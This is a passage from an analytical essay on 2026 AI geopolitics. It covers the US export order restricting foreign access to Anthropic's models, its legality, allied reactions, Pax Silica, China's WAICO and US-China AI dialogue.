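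The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls.

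| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organizations |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved American organizations, with talks about others |

Foreigners got the public model back, except in China, where Anthropic does not allow its use, but they did not automatically get the stronger model, Mythos. Anthropic had earlier planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, and it was still discussing foreign partners with the government in July. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. OpenAI had meanwhile released its GPT-5.6 model in stages because of government concerns, so the new caution extended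 beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

### Did the order protect foreigners?

Anthropic itself supplies much of the government's case. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable's millions of users from using that ability. If a jailbreak had removed them, criminals could have attacked a hospital in Manila as easily as one in Ohio, and the Manila hospital might have had fewer people to defend it. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, made this argument on 25 June, saying in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that the government had managed releases carefully so that "friends and partners around the world"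 would not come under attack.

Officials also had to decide with incomplete information. Users would lose some days of work in a mistaken shutdown, but mistakenly waiting might allow irreversible damage. If Sacks is right, officials had already tried making a request.

This reasoning fits the shutdown better than the order. Under the order as Lutnick wrote it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian defending a hospital's computers in Boston could not. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) plausibly suggests that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and export law was the tool it had. If so, foreigners were not the specific target, and the worldwide shutdown was closer to what officials wanted than the text of their letter was.

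How the government restored access is harder to explain as protection for everyone. Its official had said access would return once American systems were ready, and the first organizations to get Mythos back were American. The government answers to Americans, so it may have good reason to protect their power stations first. But foreign power stations faced the same attackers, and their defenders had to wait longer for the best tool.

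The order gave less protection if attackers could do the same work with other models. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws that Fable had found. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also described the capability as common. Some of its signatories use rival models for security work every day.

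Suppose models still on the market can find 95 of the 100 hidden flaws in a hospital's software. Withdrawing Fable denies attackers at most the other five, and it also denies the hospital's staff the chance to repair them first. The Stamos letter objected more generally that the order had taken the best models from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

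Sacks had argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and recalled that Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. The government may also have known more than it revealed. If a Chinese group had used Mythos, it might have copied some of the model's abilities, and no later order could have reversed that. But Albergotti's report relies on one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak.

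The dispute produced one public benefit, a new Anthropic filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. People everywhere benefit from any attacks it prevents, though it also causes more harmless programming requests to be refused. Anthropic could probably have added the filter without an order, but if Sacks's account is accurate, it might not have acted as quickly.

### The legal objections

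American export law has long covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department can also tell a company privately that a particular sale needs a licence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the department has done this fairly often for chips going to China, but calls an order covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

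The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two further novelties. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the files and code that make it up. It had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 holding that a company that lets foreigners use its software over the internet is not exporting it. When someone in Lyon asks Fable a question, the model stays in its data centre and only an answer crosses the border. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

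Lutnick restricted all of the models' answers to foreigners, including help with a school essay. The department could argue that an answer containing working attack code is as dangerous as many goods it controls, but that would justify restricting only such answers. One of the rules he cited concerns the risk that technology will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had some factual basis. A narrower order might have been easy to evade, since a Russian agent can pose as a customer in London. Still, no earlier use of the rule had applied to every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

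The order also covered re-exports, so a foreign company that passed its access to someone in a third country would need American permission. The United States was thus claiming the right to direct foreigners outside its borders, as it had with Clinton's 1996 penalties on foreign oil companies. The EFF, an American civil liberties group, objected on other grounds. It treats code as a form of speech, and it called the controls haphazard because other companies' models faced only a voluntary review.

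### Notice, voice and appeal

Anthropic had some warning of the order, though it and Sacks dispute how much. Its foreign customers learned of it only when the service stopped. Kerry wrote that the administration had blindsided its allies. The government did not publish the letter, so the allies had to learn its terms from the company and the press.

Allies had no part in the decision. Britain asked for an exemption at that week's G7 summit, and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, but this did not secure British access. Similarly, in 1946 Congress shut Britain out of the atomic programme it had helped to build.

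Foreign users also had no procedure for appeal. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the American government, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. They did not ask about the effect on users abroad, who do not vote for them.

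These failings matter less if the United States claimed only that it was permitted to impose the restrictions. A country may usually refuse to sell a dangerous product abroad without asking its foreign customers. But Helberg presented the restrictions as a service to friends and partners, so it matters whether they wanted it. Unlike captives on a slave ship before a rescue, the British government could be consulted, and its request for an exemption shows that it preferred access to the model over the protection.

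Britain's preference cannot decide the question for other countries, because an attacker who reached Fable through a British account could have struck anywhere. A hospital in the Philippines might have welcomed the shutdown. This is a reason to consult more countries, which a published rule with a deadline for objections would have allowed, at least once the first emergency had passed. Buchanan and Keohane would also require enough published evidence for outsiders to judge the decision. Anthropic itself asked for a transparent process, set by statute, in which the government could block unsafe releases.

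### What allies said and what they have paid for

The European Commission responded moderately at first. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that measures against a shared danger should not discriminate against partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called at the G7 summit for "broad and inclusive" access. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight.

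Gabriel Attal, a candidate to succeed Macron, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran fired on other countries' ships in a strait they had a right to use, while the United States withheld an American company's product, so the comparison is unfair in that respect. But customers in both cases had come to rely on something that one government could cut off, the kind of dependence Carney had warned about at Davos in January. In July, Omran Sharaf, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, made a more practical request, asking that trusted partners help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

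President Trump told Axios that the difficulty was America "leading everybody by a lot," and that Europe was losing its way in business. Many European politicians agreed with him about Europe. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reported calls from France, Finland and Germany for European models and data centres. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

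The EU's main plan for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software came before the order. The Commission published it on 3 June. It aims to triple European data centre capacity in five to seven years and sets a target of €422 billion, about $490 billion, in investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Even if it all arrives, it amounts to about $49 billion a year across all these areas. Meta alone plans to invest $125 billion this year, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's proposed rules would apply a strong European standard to only about a tenth of cloud contracts, and the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble."

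France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, and its German counterpart made a similar change. These contracts reduce dependence on the United States but do not give Europe a frontier model. Mistral, the French company closest to having one, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, though many of these must have begun before June.

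AI Frontiers argues that the shutdown did little immediate harm, because most European businesses could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or a cheaper open model instead. It also argues that Europe has more bargaining power than one would expect from its weak AI companies. American laboratories are so short of computing power that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor $1.25 billion a month for it, and European countries could offer to host data centres. A company that relied on those data centres would lose heavily if Washington cut Europe off. This would give Europe some influence well before it could build a rival model, but not if the American government were willing to accept those losses.

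The distrust may outlast the order by years. Kerry was running the Commerce Department in 2013 when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how American agencies collected foreigners' internet messages. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people abroad. The administration later added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

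### Pax Silica

On 25 June, while the order was still in force, the European Commission signed the EU up to Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). The United States had founded it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), it had 25 signatories by August. The Netherlands, which at first took part without signing, had joined by June. India and the United Arab Emirates are also members, but Canada and Mexico are not.

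The coalition covers everything AI needs, from minerals and electricity to chips, data centres and models. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) explains that the United States has mostly chosen members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and money to invest. Helberg told the Financial Times that no existing group was suited to managing the AI economy (quoted in Brussels Report, 2026). He offered the coalition as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. He thought the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments.

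The members of Pax Silica have promised very little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* they "encourage" joint projects, "intend" to strengthen cooperation, and recognize the importance of helping one another protect sensitive technology. The text provides for no votes, budget or method of settling disputes. According to Agence Europe, the EU joined on the condition that it would keep its own export controls and screening of foreign investment. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that France had called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe. The declaration's loose wording gives little support to that charge, although a country can become dependent without signing a binding promise.

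Thirty-five countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* that June. They support regulation that encourages innovation and plan to cooperate on research, energy and chips. They also plan to explore exporting AI technology together. Helberg said the idea was that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction." The Commerce Department had imposed its restrictions on Fable thirteen days earlier. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technology.

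In return, members get help buying American AI products, but their companies apparently cannot join the consortia that will export them. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean found few tangible results by the summer, among them a training curriculum developed with Stanford University and a planned industrial zone in the Philippines. IANS's *AI security* (2026) quotes Helberg calling the coalition a "two-way street" and reports that the United States has also offered Panama $50 million for a system to speed up shipments.

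The June order showed that membership in Pax Silica did not guarantee access to American AI models. The signatories had promised to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India were all members when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and they lost Fable along with everyone else. Intelsat's members had written rights to the technical knowledge they were paying for and votes on how to run the system. Pax Silica's members have neither, so the United States can decide case by case what benefits membership brings.

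They still have reasons to join. Chips and minerals matter to them whatever happens to Fable, and a small country may get a better hearing inside the group than outside it. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't."

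Washington may not let these countries divide their loyalties for long. In August the State Department prepared a letter to tell the 35 countries that had signed the AI statement to choose between the American coalition and a rival one led by China (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026)). The statement they signed in June does not mention China or include a request to refuse anyone else's offer.

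## China's rival offer and how other countries respond

China leads the other coalition that countries can join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials say WAICO will help make AI an "international public good," and they contrast it with American attempts to control the technology. They were already criticizing American power before WAICO existed. Even if their criticisms are right, they don't show that China has a better claim to act for everyone.

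### The criticism of American hegemony

In February 2023 China's Foreign Ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which lists alleged abuses of American political, military, economic, technological and cultural power. The ministry complained that a 100-dollar bill costs about 17 cents to print, while foreigners must hand over 100 dollars' worth of goods to get one. It also accused the United States of using export controls and pressure on the telecoms company Huawei to hold back other countries' development.

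Several of these complaints match ones that Western scholars such as Porter and O'Rourke have documented. But the 17-cent figure exaggerates the American profit, because foreigners keep most of their dollar savings in securities on which the United States pays interest. The ministry also listed harms but no benefits, although China grew rich partly by selling to American consumers.

China has used similar leverage itself. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the rule for a year. With the rule, China claimed a right to control dealings between foreigners outside its borders, as the United States did with its order on Anthropic's models.

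The Chinese government addressed the subject again on 17 June 2026, five days after that American order, in a white paper on "more just and equitable global governance." *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, spoke at the press conference launching the paper. He said that China rejected technological monopolies and "closed and exclusive development models," and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Officials had presumably written the paper before the order, but foreigners who had just lost access to Fable had a new reason to agree with Zhou about monopolies.

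In September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China. The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, replied that a moratorium would give China the lead. Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run newspaper Global Times thought both men wanted to contain China. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprints the Global Times article, in which the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

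Ma's suspicion is reasonable, since the proposal would protect an American lead that Amodei openly wants. But the article cites an estimate that the best American models are only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones. With a lead that small, even someone who cared only about safety might ask for limits on China as well. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both announced slowdowns at their companies that month. Those announcements are some evidence against Ma's prediction, though outsiders can't easily check whether the companies have slowed down.

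### AI as an international public good

Xi set out China's alternative at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), an admiring account in a state magazine, reports that he wanted AI development to be a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) adds that he called open-source AI a "rare historic opportunity" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices between rich and poor countries. He also urged governments to keep AI under human oversight and prepare for systems that escape control. Without naming the United States, he criticized countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others.

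An open-weight model fits the definition of a public good better than most of what Miran wanted foreigners to pay for. The Beijing company Moonshot unveiled one such model, Kimi K3, at the conference. Anyone can download it, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. China Today reports more than 10 billion downloads of open models, although one engineer may account for hundreds of them. Openness also protects users from a shutdown like the one foreigners experienced in June, because nobody can withdraw a model already running on someone else's computers.

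Countries without enough computing power may be unable to use the model even if it is free. A large model requires expensive chips and steady electricity, which a health ministry in a poor country may not have. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for wider access to computing power as well as to advanced models, according to Caixin Global.

Xi also promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. It would set up centres for applying AI with six regional and political groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system called MAZU. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, so the courses would average between seven and eight places per member a year. A place on a course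 is not a public good, because only one person can fill it and the organizers decide whom to admit. MAZU is closer to a public good within each country that gets it, because a flood warning on the radio reaches everyone who is listening, but China can choose which 30 countries get access.

### What WAICO's members have joined

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, it will be an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its members commit to the principles of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation," and aim to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article does not describe any power to bind members, inspect laboratories or punish violations, or explain how members will vote or share the costs.

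Brazil's government described WAICO in more practical terms, bne IntelliNews reports. The government expected it to narrow gaps in access to AI and to let members coordinate strategy, share good practice and collaborate on research, including on open-source systems. By this description, WAICO is a forum for cooperation and aid rather than a regulator.

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. These make up 28 of the 29, so Western Europe and North America were almost entirely absent. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed at the end of July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

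By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the agreement, Cao and Sun (2026) reported on 9 November in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China was still preparing to put the organization into operation. Most of the promised benefits have therefore not yet been delivered, and China promised many of them itself, outside the founding agreement.

### Does China have a better claim?

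China is permitted to give away models and training places, but people who download Kimi K3 have not thereby agreed to Chinese leadership. They have accepted a benefit, in Simmons's sense, but not from a cooperative scheme, because Moonshot offers its model to strangers who have not committed to sharing burdens. If China later asked a Kenyan company to follow its rules because the company had used a Chinese model, the company could reply, as Nozick did about the neighbourhood broadcasts, that receiving a benefit did not oblige it to give something in return.

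Most of these models also came from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, not from the Chinese state. These companies have commercial reasons to give models away, such as winning users and weakening rivals that charge more. American and French companies have released open models too. If publishing a model gave a country standing to speak for humanity, several countries would have it, including the United States.

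Open models can also do harm, and a company can't recall one that turns out to be dangerous. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The testers worked for China's main rival, but Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values." A foreign developer who notices such a bias can often retrain an open model to remove it, which is an advantage over a closed model.

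WAICO gives China a somewhat better claim than the downloads do, because governments chose to join. Its 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193 but have more than a third of the world's people, roughly half of them in China. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies, so their decisions to join carry weight. Membership is weaker evidence of what people want in Belarus, Cuba, Iran and China itself, which do not hold competitive national elections. But agreeing to consultation and shared research does not authorize China to decide for the other members, let alone for the countries that stayed out.

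Despite Zhou's support for the United Nations, WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. But he warned, in the speech quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), that a technology affecting all humanity "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." The Shanghai organization would fit that principle if it mainly ran training courses, but less easily if it wrote technical standards under Chinese leadership and expected others to adopt them.

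The Trump administration objects to such schemes on different grounds. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This objection would apply equally to a UN regulator, so it does not show that China's organization is unfair. American allies have a narrower reason for caution, because a body based in Shanghai and built largely by China's government might favour Chinese companies and standards. Published voting rules and an independent budget would help address this concern, as Intelsat's written shares did for its members.

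### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have agreed on one small service that they could provide together. After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI."

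The United States and China did not agree to limit what anyone may build or to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

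A simple example shows why the missing details matter. Suppose giving a warning does a country 5 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and spares the other country 20. If each has one incident a year and both give warnings, each comes out 15 ahead. But either could do better by receiving warnings and giving none, so the exchange will last only if withholding a warning has consequences. Until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, one that hears nothing can't tell whether the other broke its promise or thought the matter too minor to report.

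Chinese commentators have seen the same problem. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks define serious risks, set reporting deadlines and decide what to do about a country that fails to report. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who thought his state could start cooperating before the federal government did.

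It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit, which China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on the subject. The governments promised to hold another in November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November, still described the next round as due that month and reported no such meeting.

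Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers the subject in one sentence, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If so, they went beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account does not mention military operations, and neither government described a way to check compliance.

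Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made bold joint action very difficult.

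The incident channel avoided this difficulty because it required so little of either country. Neither had to stop building anything first, as Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to do, and either could leave without losing much. Rivals can therefore provide some safety together even when neither accepts the other's leadership. A limit on dangerous models would be much harder to achieve because of the temptation to cheat that Aschenbrenner described.

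A communication channel helps in a crisis only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular meetings of the dialogue could help build that habit, so the uncertainty about the November meeting matters more than a missed meeting usually would.

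A channel between two governments also excludes all the others. If a Chinese model began attacking hospital computers in several countries, China would have promised to tell the United States but not the Philippines. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two countries could at least pass serious warnings on to others.

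### Countries that deal with both sides

Kazakhstan signed both WAICO's agreement and the American-led statement on AI opportunity. In mid-July it was the only country that had signed both, according to a Reuters source familiar with the Trump administration's position, cited by bne IntelliNews. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai, offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, none of which the American statement prohibited.

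bne IntelliNews interprets the small overlap as reluctance among American partners to back a Chinese-led body. It could equally reflect reluctance among China's partners to join an American one, and the number alone cannot settle which. A different count may be more informative. With 35 countries in one group, 29 in the other and one in both, about 130 of the UN's 193 members had joined neither. Some may simply not have received an invitation or made up their minds, but neither coalition could claim to represent most of the world's governments.

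Countries can also use both sides' technology without joining both coalitions. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on a model from the American company Meta. The next month Singapore helped found Pax Silica. The country could depend on American partners for chips and still use Chinese software, because Alibaba had published a model that Singapore's engineers could download and adapt.

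Others went to Shanghai with specific requests. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted to use AI to fight online fraud and human trafficking, and he welcomed Chinese participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. His government may well value Chinese help with scams without wanting China to decide how Thailand regulates AI. Governments that bargain issue by issue give neither power general authority.

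Many governments have backed the United Nations when they had the chance. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint an independent scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The vote shows that many of these countries want a source of expert judgment that belongs to neither the United States nor China. It does not show that they would accept a UN regulator, because the panel will assess evidence and cannot make rules.

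This middle course may become harder to maintain if Washington makes its partners choose a side, as the State Department was preparing to do in August, or if China puts similar pressure on countries that depend on its trade. If countries joined under such pressure, their membership would be weak evidence of consent, as Portugal's signature was in 1842.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Governments may not share their citizens' views. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Its report, *How People Around the World View AI*, draws on interviews with more than 28,000 adults outside the United States and on a separate American survey. The median share who trusted the EU was 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States, 27 percent for China and 55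 percent for people's own government.

The EU's lead partly reflects which countries Pew chose. Nine of the 25 are members, so many respondents were rating a body that already makes laws for them and whose parliament they elect. Pew did not survey China, and only three of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. Still, the EU came first without having the most powerful AI companies, which suggests that people do not automatically trust whoever leads in AI to regulate it.

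Pew interviewed people outside the United States between January and April 2025, more than a year before Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models and China launched WAICO, so opinions may have changed since then. Its question was about effectiveness, so even a high score would not have shown consent to American authority. A Kenyan might trust the United States to regulate American companies competently and still object to American rules for Kenyan ones.

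China does better in surveys that cover more of the world, though these measure its general reputation, not opinions about AI. The Alliance of Democracies Foundation's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* surveyed more than 110,000 people in 100 countries in April 2025. China's net rating, the share of positive views minus negative ones, was plus 14. The United States' was minus 5, down from plus 22 a year earlier. Such a large fall in one year suggests that a good reputation is an unreliable basis for a lasting right to lead.

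People seem more willing to accept rules that countries make together. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About three-quarters wanted international laws on AI, slightly more than wanted regulation by their own governments. The researchers did not ask who should write those laws or what people would give up to get them. International rules may be popular partly because they are still vague.
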